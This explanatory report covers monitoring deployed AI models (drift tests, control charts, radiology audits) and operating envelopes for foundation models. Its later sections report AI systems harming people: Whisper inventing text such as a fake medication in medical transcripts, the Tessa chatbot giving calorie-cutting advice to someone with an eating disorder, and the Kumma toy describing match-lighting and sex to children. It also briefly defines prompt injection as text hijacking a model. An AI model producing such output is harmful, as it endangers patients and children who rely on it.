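| Human judgments | Silent trials, disagreement audits | When someone reviews the cases | Mistakes that people and the model share |
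| True outcomes | Accuracy and calibration | Days for sepsis, a year or more for loan defaults | Cases whose outcome nobody learns |

### Unfamiliar inputs

The simplest check uses the information stored with each input. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends confirming that a scan is of the right type, shows the right body part and was taken with suitable settings. Software can do this before the model runs and send any scan that fails the check to a radiologist. But such rules only catch problems that someone has anticipated.

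An *out-of-distribution detector* flags unfamiliar inputs without needing a rule for each kind. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes one that a team led by FDA researchers built for medical images. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. The detector measures how similar this list is to the average for familiar images, and flags the image if the similarity is more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

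A detector built on adult chest X-rays flagged 98.4% of images that weren't chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 0.9% of adult chest X-rays. When the task was to flag children's chest X-rays, it caught 85.4% of them but wrongly flagged 14.9% of the adult ones.

Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, including four of children. On average, the detector would flag 3.4 of the children's X-rays and 14.3 of the adults', so about four in five flags would be false. Reading the patient's age from the file would work much better. A detector like this is more useful for changes that the file doesn't record.

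### Two-sample tests

A *two-sample test* compares a batch of recent data with an earlier batch and estimates how likely it is that chance alone would produce a difference that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one variable at a time and measures the largest gap between the two batches in the share of cases at or below any given value.

With enough data, such a test flags trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of a lender whose customers go from 50% men to 50.5% men. With 100,000 customers in each batch, chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.15% of the time, so the test flags a shift that hardly any lender would care about. With small batches, tests often miss real shifts. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021), the best of six detectors had an accuracy of 13% with 10 cases and 69%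 with 1,000.

Testing one variable at a time can also miss a change in how the variables are related. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this by converting each complete row of data into a list of features, averaging the lists in each batch, and measuring the distance between the two averages. With suitable features, this can reveal any difference between the two joint distributions.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tests for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They began with five families of artificial data in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed but the distribution of the inputs didn't. The standard tests of single inputs never detected the change in four families, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data was generated. MMD, applied to inputs and outcomes together, detected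 the change every time.

The researchers then added artificial outcomes to 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol's recommendation system and altered some of the outcomes partway through. When they altered about 5–10% of the outcomes in the whole table, a fast version of MMD flagged 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When they altered less than 0.6%, it flagged almost none of the affected segments. The true false-alarm rate may be slightly higher than 3.2%, because they set the threshold using some of the same unaffected segments.

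Three of the other four tests flagged at least 98% of the unaffected segments, which made them useless at their default settings. One of the three did so because some columns resembled ID numbers, whose values differ between almost any two parts of a table.

MMD needed the true outcomes to succeed. Pullu and colleagues say that in live use, the model's own predictions would replace them. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs, so they add no information about whether the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Without true outcomes, MMD would miss a pure concept shift, as the simpler tests did.

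### The population stability index

Lenders commonly monitor their scorecards with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide applicants into bands, usually by score, and compare the share in each band now with the share when they built the scorecard:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j)

Here q_j is the original share of applicants in band j, P_j is the current share, and the sum runs over all bands. Suppose the low-, medium- and high-risk bands originally held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%.

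| Band | Original share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The lender would therefore treat 0.14 as a small change. *A critical review* warns that these limits ignore the number of applicants and bands, which both affect how large an index chance alone can produce. The index also doesn't show the direction of the change. It would still have been 0.14 if the shares had gone from 35%, 30% and 35% to 50%, 30% and 20%, although the applicants would have become safer.

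A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't include defaults. Suppose the default rates in the three bands were originally 2%, 5% and 10%, for an overall rate of 4.5%. The shift in the table would raise the overall rate to 5.7%. If the shares had instead stayed the same while the default rate in every band doubled, the overall rate would be 9%, but the index would be zero because each P_j would still equal q_j.

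The index also can't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the lender measures them. *A critical review* gives the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit inquiries as high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, many people will move into a riskier band without becoming riskier. The original lender would need to correct the inquiry count, whereas a real change in applicants might call for a new scorecard.

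### Control charts

A *control chart* plots a statistic over time, such as the daily share of patients a model flags, and raises an alarm when the statistic leaves its normal range. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible.

The simplest chart raises an alarm when the figure is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. This works well for large, sudden changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small changes that persist, because it adds up the deviations:

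S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's figure, μ is the usual mean and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, and a second sum detects decreases in the same way. Common settings are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h.

If the daily figure rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by half a standard deviation a day, ignoring random variation, and passes the limit on the ninth day. The simple chart has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing its limit each day, so the average wait is about 44 days, assuming the daily figures vary independently and follow a normal distribution. But the CUSUM chart also produces more false alarms, about one every 170 days compared with one every 370 for the simple chart. A hospital with 20 CUSUM charts would get a false alarm roughly every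 eight days.

Zamzmi and colleagues compared the two charts in a simulation with 100 CT images a day. After a month, they raised the share of images with an unusual viewing angle from at most 1% to 3–5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later. The simple chart raised one on day 34, but most of the following days were back within its limits, so staff might have dismissed the alarm as a fluke. In another simulation, the CUSUM chart quickly detected the addition of children's X-rays, but it had also raised false alarms before then.

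Control charts can also track a model's outputs. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images from an NHS trust. They estimated how often each product would report each finding, given the patients' ages and sexes, so that an older group of patients would not by itself trigger an alarm. They then used CUSUM charts to check whether the odds of each finding had doubled or halved.

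The charts raised four alarms, but each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of charts. Forty charts would produce two false alarms on average. The study also didn't check the diagnoses, so it can't show whether either product had become less accurate.

An output chart can be very effective at detecting a large change. A chart of daily alert rates would have clearly shown the surge in sepsis alerts that led Michigan's hospital to pause its model, and a chart of recall rates would have clearly shown Mia's rate tripling after the mammography upgrade.

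### Silent trials and disagreement audits

Radiologists can help find errors that these charts miss. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an example audit of a tool that looks for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. It starts with a *silent trial*, in which the AI processes the X-rays but clinicians don't see the results. The radiologists' reports are therefore independent of the AI, and reviewers can examine the cases where the two disagree. The hospital also learns how many cases the radiologists missed that the AI would have caught.

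Once clinicians start using the tool, the hospital repeats the audit periodically. In the simplest version, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged during a set period. This gives the positive predictive value but doesn't reveal missed cases. A more thorough audit uses language software to find radiology reports that mention a pneumothorax and compares them with the AI's results. This finds cases the AI missed, but only if the radiologist caught them.

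If the AI and the radiologist both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the case as a correct negative. Reviewing a random sample of the X-rays that both called clear could reveal some of these errors, but it is inefficient for rare conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the AI and the radiologist miss the same 10. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 500 would probably find none of them.

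Hospitals can also track how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the college's illustrative example, the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The hospital reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely until it understands the cause. The college lets each hospital choose the size of its audits, which affects how likely chance is to produce such a rise. With 100 cases in each audit, chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, but with 1,000 it would do so very rarely.

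A falling disagreement rate could be a warning too. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed about the same at one trust but rose from about 70% to just over 80% at the other. Readers at the second trust might have learned when the AI was reliable, or they might have stopped checking it carefully. Without confirmed diagnoses, the study could not distinguish between these explanations. A hospital could investigate by occasionally having radiologists read a sample of scans without seeing the AI's results.

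### Why many radiologists don't monitor their AI

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the US in 2024. Ten weren't monitoring any AI, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage. All 16 were chosen for their experience or interest in AI, so monitoring may be even less common among radiologists in general. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents didn't compare the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's.

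The radiologists' most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One had done the work unpaid. Some departments had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but radiologists used it inconsistently and often only when the AI was wrong. One radiologist pointed out that an extra click for every scan defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

Other obstacles were outside the radiologists' control. Some vendors offered little help, and one had provided no way to give feedback. Rules on patient data limited what hospitals could share with vendors. There was no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what to report. Some radiologists distrusted the language software that would make large audits practical, because its mistakes would be hard to distinguish from the AI's.

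Monitoring can also fail because data isn't kept long enough. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested deleted its raw data after 30 days. Most of the data they needed from the second trust was gone by the time they tried to collect it, so they could report the input and output checks for only one trust.

### Waiting for outcomes

Actual outcomes are the best evidence of whether a model still works, but they often arrive too late to prevent harm. A lender that counts defaults over 12 months can't fully check this month's predictions for a year. By then it may have issued another year of loans using the same model.

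A hospital or lender can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the outcome of every case. In its experiments, *Failing Loudly* (2018) found that labeling about 0.1% to 1% of cases was enough for a good estimate of a classifier's accuracy. An estimate of about 90% from 400 randomly chosen cases would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

That sample would be much too small to show how many cases of a rare disease the model misses. If 2% of patients have the disease, only about eight of the 400 would have it. A model that missed all eight could still be 98% accurate. The hospital would have to look specifically for patients with the disease, for example by searching later diagnoses and checking what the model had predicted for those patients.

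For some machines, an accident may be the first actual outcome against which a model's predictions can be checked, as with the Super Puma helicopter gear that cracked while its vibration readings looked normal.

### Shifts that do no harm

A shift alarm doesn't prove that a model has become worse. *Failing Loudly* includes a change to images that the tests detected but that didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Further testing would have extended the operating envelope to include those images.

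Even a change in a model's errors may not affect decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on later patients, including some from the pandemic. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium no longer matched the actual rates, but the AUROC didn't change significantly, and the number of alerts didn't surge during the pandemic.

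The researchers also calculated each model's *net benefit*, which credits correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If doctors would act on a risk of 20%, for example, each false alert cancels a quarter of a correct one (0.2/0.8). Net benefit didn't change significantly at the thresholds that mattered.

This result is reassuring, but the study may have missed small changes because only about 2% of patients had sepsis or delirium. It also counted an alert as correct even if it came after the illness had begun, so it can't show whether alerts still came early enough to be useful.

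The best response to an alarm is usually to find the cause and check some recent outcomes before changing the model. If a wrong answer could be fatal, it may be safer to pause the model during the investigation, provided staff can manage without it.

### A monitor's own envelope

Even a monitor that did well in testing can fail under other conditions. Zamzmi and colleagues tried a version of their detector that used an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It flagged 91.2% of the images that weren't chest X-rays, but only 1.4% of the CT images from an unusual angle.

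The detector that did best on the CT images caught 98.5% of those taken from an unusual angle, but its developers had trained it with examples of such images, so that figure doesn't show how well it would detect a kind of image they hadn't anticipated.

Moving a monitor to another hospital can also cause problems. When Zamzmi and colleagues gave their American chest X-ray detector images from a hospital in Spain, it flagged 85.2% of them. They counted this as a success because they wanted it to detect a change of source. But if the Spanish hospital had installed the same detector unchanged, most of its ordinary X-rays would have been flagged, and staff would soon have learned to ignore the warnings.

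Adjusting the monitor to local data solves that problem, but a control chart only detects changes from a baseline, and the local baseline may itself be bad. If a Scottish clinic had installed Mia with its preset threshold and used the first few months as the baseline, the chart would not have flagged a recall rate of nearly 50%. To catch this, the clinic would have needed to compare the AI's recall rate with its radiologists' before starting the chart.

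Hospitals and lenders can test a monitor by giving it data that contains the changes they are worried about. A hospital could add some stored children's scans to a copy of its adult data, or thicken the image slices, and record how many days pass before an alarm. It should also run the monitor on data from several ordinary months to count the false alarms. These tests need no new patients, and the hospital can repeat them whenever it updates the model or the monitor.

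## Do foundation models have an operating envelope?

A hospital can test a monitor by mixing children's scans into adult data because the hospital knows the model's purpose and usual inputs. People can use a foundation model for almost anything, so the hospital may not know either.

### What changes in a deployment

Suppose a hospital uses a general chat model to summarize discharge letters. Software can check that a bleed detector's input is a head scan, but a chat model accepts any text, and no test sample can represent everything people might type. The developer tested the model's general abilities without knowing about the discharge letters, and left customers to decide what to use it for.

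A nurse can repurpose a foundation model in seconds by pasting in a medication chart and asking for a child's dose, and the model will probably return a fluent answer. Repurposing a specialized model, by contrast, often involves a purchase or at least a meeting, where someone could ask for evidence that it works for the new use.

The developer may also replace the model with a newer version while the hospital's own software stays the same. This resembles the update that changed the lung-nodule counter's measurements more than it resembles drift, because the model itself changes. But the maker of a nodule counter can test each update on lung nodules, whereas the developer of a chat model doesn't know that anyone needs updates tested on discharge letters.

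### Whisper and medical notes

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, turns speech into text and can translate it into English. It does fewer things than a chat model but fits the definition of a foundation model because OpenAI trained it on a broad collection of recordings and other companies adapt it for many purposes.

OpenAI's model card for Whisper reports that the company evaluated the model mainly on transcription and translation, with strong transcription results in about ten languages. OpenAI urges users to test the model in their own setting before deploying it, and recommends against using it in high-risk domains such as decision-making. It also warns that transcripts may contain words nobody spoke, possibly because the model tries to predict the next word while also transcribing the audio.

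Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper invents text. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 interview clips, averaging ten seconds each, through the model and found invented text in the transcripts of 187 (1.4%). About 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a false name or a made-up health condition. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the researchers searched for clips whose transcripts differed between two runs and so missed any invented text that appeared identically in both.

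A low rate per clip can still affect most long recordings. A 15-minute recording contains 90 ten-second clips. At 1.4% per clip, it would have about a 72% chance of containing at least one invention, if the errors were independent. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, according to Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. (Schellmann was also one of Koenecke's coauthors.)

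Pauses seem to make invented text more likely. Koenecke and colleagues found it in transcripts of 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. On average, the aphasia clips had no detectable speech for 41% of their duration, compared with 15% for the others.

Whisper does far worse on recordings with no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of them. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of recordings. They cut the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activations, but this made its transcription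 of real speech slightly less accurate. Whisper therefore performs badly on silence, which is usually part of a visit to the doctor.

Despite OpenAI's warning, health care providers soon began using Whisper. Burke and Schellmann reported that by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla that transcribes and summarizes visits. Nabla estimated that the tool had handled about 7 million visits.

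Whisper's error rate isn't the error rate of Nabla's tool, though. Nabla (2024) explains in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it retrained the model on 7,000 hours of medical audio. Instead of putting the raw transcript in the patient's record, software drafts a note from it, splits the note into separate facts and uses a language model to check each one against the transcript and other information about the patient. The clinician is then supposed to review the note while the visit is still fresh in memory.

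These are sensible safeguards, but checking a note against the transcript can't reliably catch an error in the transcript itself. If the transcript contains an invented drug, a note that lists the drug will match it. Whisper invented a medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics", in one of the clips Koenecke and colleagues studied. Nabla also deletes the audio by default to protect privacy, so nobody can check later what the patient said unless a clinician has opted to keep the recording.

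In a second post, Nabla (2024) reported that its retrained model invented nothing on the 187 clips where Whisper had invented text. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Koenecke and colleagues had picked those clips after an early 2023 version of Whisper failed on them, and a retrained model may fail on others. Whisper itself had improved by December 2023, when it invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips. The clips also came from research interviews, in which people retold fairy tales and described pictures, not from medical visits.

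Better evidence about the tool came later from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a two-month randomized trial in which 238 physicians had access to Nabla, to a similar Microsoft product, or to neither. Physicians in the Nabla group used it in about 7,000 visits, and their time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% relative to the control group. They reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with an average rating of 2.8 on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

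The ratings depend on physicians noticing the errors, and some are hard to notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of software that turned "upper right canine" into "upper left canine", which reads just as naturally. The ratings also don't separate invented speech from other mistakes.

The evidence shows that Whisper poses a risk, but not how many patients, if any, have been harmed by invented text in their notes. Burke and Schellmann point out that this is hard to find out because medical visits are confidential.

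### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

With Nabla's tool, the deployer knew which model it was adapting, but Tessa's sponsor says it didn't know a generative model had been added to its chatbot.

Researchers built the chatbot Tessa with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which delivered eight scripted conversations to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers screened out women who already had one and told them where to find treatment.

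Tessa was mainly a rule-based program, but one component used AI to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore not truly rule-based. However, the component could only help select a reply that people had written in advance.

Even a scripted reply could be badly wrong. When one user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, the prewritten reply praised her for recognizing a moment of confidence. Chan and colleagues spent up to 60 hours over six months reviewing transcripts and rewriting replies like this one. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments they reviewed, they found only a few minor errors. This works for a script because it has a finite set of replies, and the program can't produce a bad reply again once someone has rewritten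 it.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial of the scripted program in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder were randomly assigned to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the Tessa group, and the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high. The program made no difference to depression or anxiety.

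Later in 2022, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after she sent it screenshots.

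NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered it. Accounts also differ on an earlier complaint, from October 2022, that Tessa had told a user to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this reply came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said her team hadn't written it. If both are right, somebody had changed the script as well.

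The deployment differed from the trial in its users as well as its generated replies. NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource, which would have brought in people who already had eating disorders. The trial provided no evidence about them, so even the original script would have been outside its envelope with these users.

Michigan Public documents dangerous advice but no cases of users becoming ill because of it. The risk was still serious, because a calorie target that is harmless to most people can worsen an eating disorder.

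### Chat models in children's toys

Tessa's researchers had at least tested the original program on the kind of people it was meant for. Toy companies have put general chat models into products for young children with much less evidence.

In *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the consumer group U.S. PIRG tested four toys with AI chatbots. Companies market these toys for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy of Singapore, performed worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills*. Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, discussed sex explicitly, according to The National (2025).

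CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that the testers, who were adults, conceded that a child was unlikely to mention "kink" to a teddy bear or to ask the follow-up questions an adult would. But they were surprised that the toy kept introducing explicit topics itself, which a child could encounter without asking the same questions.

In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, published tests of three toys, one of which PIRG had also tested. The group judged 27% of the responses inappropriate for children, according to Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026). That share depends heavily on what the testers asked, so it isn't the rate a child would encounter in ordinary play. The group's chief executive complained that nobody had tested the toys realistically on children. Without such tests, there is no good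 evidence that ordinary play falls within the toys' operating envelope. Common Sense Media's tests establish a risk to children, but they can't show that any child came to harm, because no children took part.

OpenAI was the developer and FoloToy the deployer. After PIRG's report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy said it would withdraw Kumma for a safety audit, and later changed the toy. According to AFP, it then ran Kumma on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that in 2026 FoloToy was advertising access to a newer OpenAI model, although OpenAI said the company was still suspended. A parent who had read a review of Kumma couldn't be sure that the toy on sale used the same model as the one reviewed.

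Developers may also know very little about who is using their models. In a later investigation, PIRG posed as a toy maker to sign up with AI companies. According to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, it built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes, and most of the companies asked for little more than an email address, a credit card and a ticked box.

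### Does broad training make envelopes obsolete?

There is a serious argument that these problems are temporary. Specialized models fail largely because their inputs differ from their training data. A model trained on enough varied data would receive few such inputs, so retesting it for every new scanner or accent would waste time and money. Retesting could also delay help for groups such as children, who may have no specialized tool.

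Some evidence suggests that larger models and models trained on more data work under a wider range of conditions. The larger image classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested was much more accurate on pixelated photographs than the standard one, and pathology models trained on more data tend to be more robust to a change of hospital. According to OpenAI, Whisper handles accents, background noise and technical language better than many existing systems, without retraining.

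But a model that is robust in general isn't necessarily robust in medicine. The pathology foundation models were still sensitive to differences between hospitals, and recent systems, including a version of ChatGPT, failed most of ClinEdge's difficult medical cases. Neither result shows that a specialized model would have done better, because neither study compared generalist and specialized models on the same unfamiliar patients.

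Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers haven't adequately tested how models that process both medical images and text perform when conditions change. Their review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, covers more than 50 studies. It sorts the models into those built for one task, those trained broadly within medicine and those trained on general data. The studies used different datasets and measures, so the review doesn't rank the groups. Of the 13 studies it examines more closely, only four included any evaluation by human experts, and eight used the same collection of chest X-rays from a single institution.

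Even a fair comparison might not show that one model is better at every hospital. Suppose a specialized detector catches 95% of bleeds at hospitals like those in its validation study and 80% elsewhere, while a generalist catches 85% everywhere. The generalist is more robust, but a hospital like those in the study would miss three times as many bleeds if it switched to the generalist. Any other hospital would have to test both models to find out which was better for its patients.

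Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, argue for deliberately narrow models. They distinguish capability, the range of tasks a model can attempt, from reliability, how consistently it succeeds at them. They conjecture that the two trade off:

R × C ≤ f(B)

Here R is reliability, C is the range of domains covered, and f(B) is a limit that rises with the computing budget B. One example is a small language model built only to analyze how beams bend under load.

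Leitão Filho and colleagues haven't proved the conjecture. Even if it holds, a very large generalist could still be more reliable than a small specialized model at the specialized model's own task, because the limit rises with the budget. A narrow model also doesn't automatically detect when it has left its domain. They want such models to fail openly, but acknowledge that developers have to build that behavior in. Their more persuasive point is that a high average across many tasks doesn't establish reliability at any one of them.

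### General ability as evidence

Inputs are only one part of an operating envelope, so even if future generalist models outperformed specialized models on every medical benchmark, that would answer only the objection about unfamiliar inputs.

Some errors come from information that the model never receives. If a helicopter's vibration readings contain no trace of a cracked gear, even a model trained on every machine in the world can't detect the crack from those readings. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes is just as hard to detect without true outcomes, and the proof of this by Garg and colleagues also applies to large models.

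The risk also depends on how the output is used. A transcript with an occasional invented sentence may be fine for searching old podcasts but dangerous for recording a patient's allergies. The people around the model affect what happens after an error. A doctor who has just seen the patient might catch an invented drug, but a colleague who reads the note a year later probably wouldn't. Whisper's benchmark scores don't show which of them will rely on the transcript.

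The argument for obsolescence is partly right, because broad training can reduce how much new evidence a deployer needs. If a model has worked well at 20 varied hospitals, the next hospital can reasonably expect good results and might start with a shorter trial. For a low-stakes task, such as drafting a party invitation, general evidence is often enough because the user can see any mistake and little depends on it. But how much evidence is enough still depends on the harm an error would do.

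### The model or the deployment?

The standard for acceptable performance depends on the use. The maker of a specialized model specifies its intended use, so it makes sense to speak of the model's own operating envelope. Each hospital's deployment also has its own envelope, because local equipment or staffing can put even a sound model outside the conditions its maker tested.

A foundation model has no single use, so it can't have an envelope in this full sense. Tests of the model alone can still establish useful facts, such as how often a given version of Whisper invents text when nobody is speaking. Every deployer of that version should know that rate, but it doesn't determine the limits of what they can build.

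Deployers can move those limits in either direction. Software that removes silence before transcription might fix much of Whisper's problem with pauses. Instructions can also make a large difference. In 125 recordings used for *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation*, Whisper made 34.4 errors per 100 characters without context and 6.6 when researchers supplied a contextual instruction. But a deployer can also make a good model unsafe by removing the person who checks its output.

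This differs from the aviation scheme described earlier, where a learned model's region sits inside the aircraft's. A deployment of a foundation model may cope with inputs the model alone handles badly, yet be suitable for only one of the thousands of tasks the model can attempt.

The full operating envelope is therefore a property of the deployment, and the evidence for it applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, users and checks. When FoloToy switched Kumma, its talking bear for children, from GPT-4o to a chatbot on Coze, it created a new deployment and needed new evidence that the bear was safe.

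## How could an envelope be documented for a foundation-model deployment?

If each deployment has its own operating envelope, each needs its own documentation. Writing it is awkward because, as with specialized models, the developer and the deployer each know only some of the facts.

### A design domain for each application

In 2023 Khlaaf proposed that anyone assessing a general model should define an operational design domain for each application, as companies do for self-driving cars. A car's design domain lists conditions such as road types and weather, which are of little use for describing text.

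Khlaaf uses five categories instead:

- the application, such as health, finance or law
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system handles and anyone who reviews its output
- the *vector*, meaning the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data, the input data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability or language
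- assets at risk, such as data, money or staff

The remaining steps come largely from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. Assessors choose one application and a level of detail, such as the whole product or a single component. They go through the categories, alone and in combination, looking for hazards. For each hazard, they record what would trigger it and what harm could follow. They also rate its severity (from minor to catastrophic) and its frequency (from improbable to frequent). They add safeguards against the hazards with the worst combinations of severity and frequency, rate the hazards again, and repeat until no unacceptable risk remains. The safeguards become requirements for the system.

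One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data didn't properly represent some groups of patients. If a doctor uses it on a patient with darker skin, it may miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood, the second-highest level on each scale.

The method also works for a chat model. Suppose a hospital uses one to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which treatments to continue. Doctors stopped a patient's blood thinner, but the model misses this because it was recorded in a scanned handwritten note. The family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient has a serious bleed. The severity is "catastrophic" because the patient could die. If such omissions affect one draft in 200, their frequency is "occasional", which covers rates between 1 in 1,000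 and 1 in 10. The hospital could have its software withhold a draft whenever the record contains scanned notes.

The figure of one in 200 is the weak point, because the hospital would have to measure that rate itself. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating how often a model will fail is an unsolved problem and leaves it outside the paper. Engineers can measure how often a valve wears out, but a model's errors depend on what it learned, which its designers don't directly control.

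A design domain describes the conditions a system is designed for, whereas an operating envelope requires evidence. A hospital could fill in every field of Khlaaf's template without testing anything, so the envelope's documentation also needs a place for test results.

Khlaaf's discussion of the person who reviews the output is particularly useful because companies often add a reviewer without deciding what that person is for. A reviewer needs time and access to the original records to correct mistakes, and may have neither if they are there only to take responsibility.

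### What the developer and the deployer each know

*From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) argues that a language model's success at a task doesn't establish that it is fit for a particular use. Levinson and Feldman group the relevant measurements into performance, interaction with users, operations and governance. For a model that drafts discharge summaries, these would include whether the draft is complete, whether the same record produces the same draft twice, and whether a doctor can trace each statement to its source. They didn't test whether their scheme leads to better decisions, but it shows that a developer can supply only some of the measurements.

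| | The developer can state | Only the deployer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, safeguards and planned updates | Local instructions, settings and connected software |
| Tests | Results on general tasks and dangerous capabilities | Results on its own cases |
| Use | Permitted and prohibited uses | Who the users are and how carefully they check |
| Data | Types of input the model accepts | What the model will really receive, including incomplete records |
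| Errors | Known kinds of failure | Who acts on a wrong answer, and how much harm follows |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes two documents that cover parts of the developer's column. A *system card* reports the tests a developer ran on a model before releasing it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, speed up AI research or attack computer systems. It also covers the model's safeguards, bias and effects on users' wellbeing.

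The card for the newer Fable 5.2 covers similar ground, according to the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One section concerns *prompt injection*, in which text that the model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. That section would be relevant to a hospital whose records include letters from outside.

The card is valuable because a hospital couldn't run most of these tests itself. But the tests mainly concern misuse and dangerous behavior, so a model that does well on them might still leave a discontinued drug out of a summary.

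Anthropic's *Usage Policy* resembles the part of an envelope that sets out excluded uses. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It lists 11 areas in which a recommendation about a person is high-risk, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. In those areas, a qualified person must review the output before anyone relies on it, and the deployer must tell the affected person that AI was involved.

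Internal drafting and summarization are exempt unless the output is itself the recommendation that someone receives. For example, a discharge summary is probably exempt if it repeats the dose that the doctors chose, but it isn't exempt if it suggests a lower dose.

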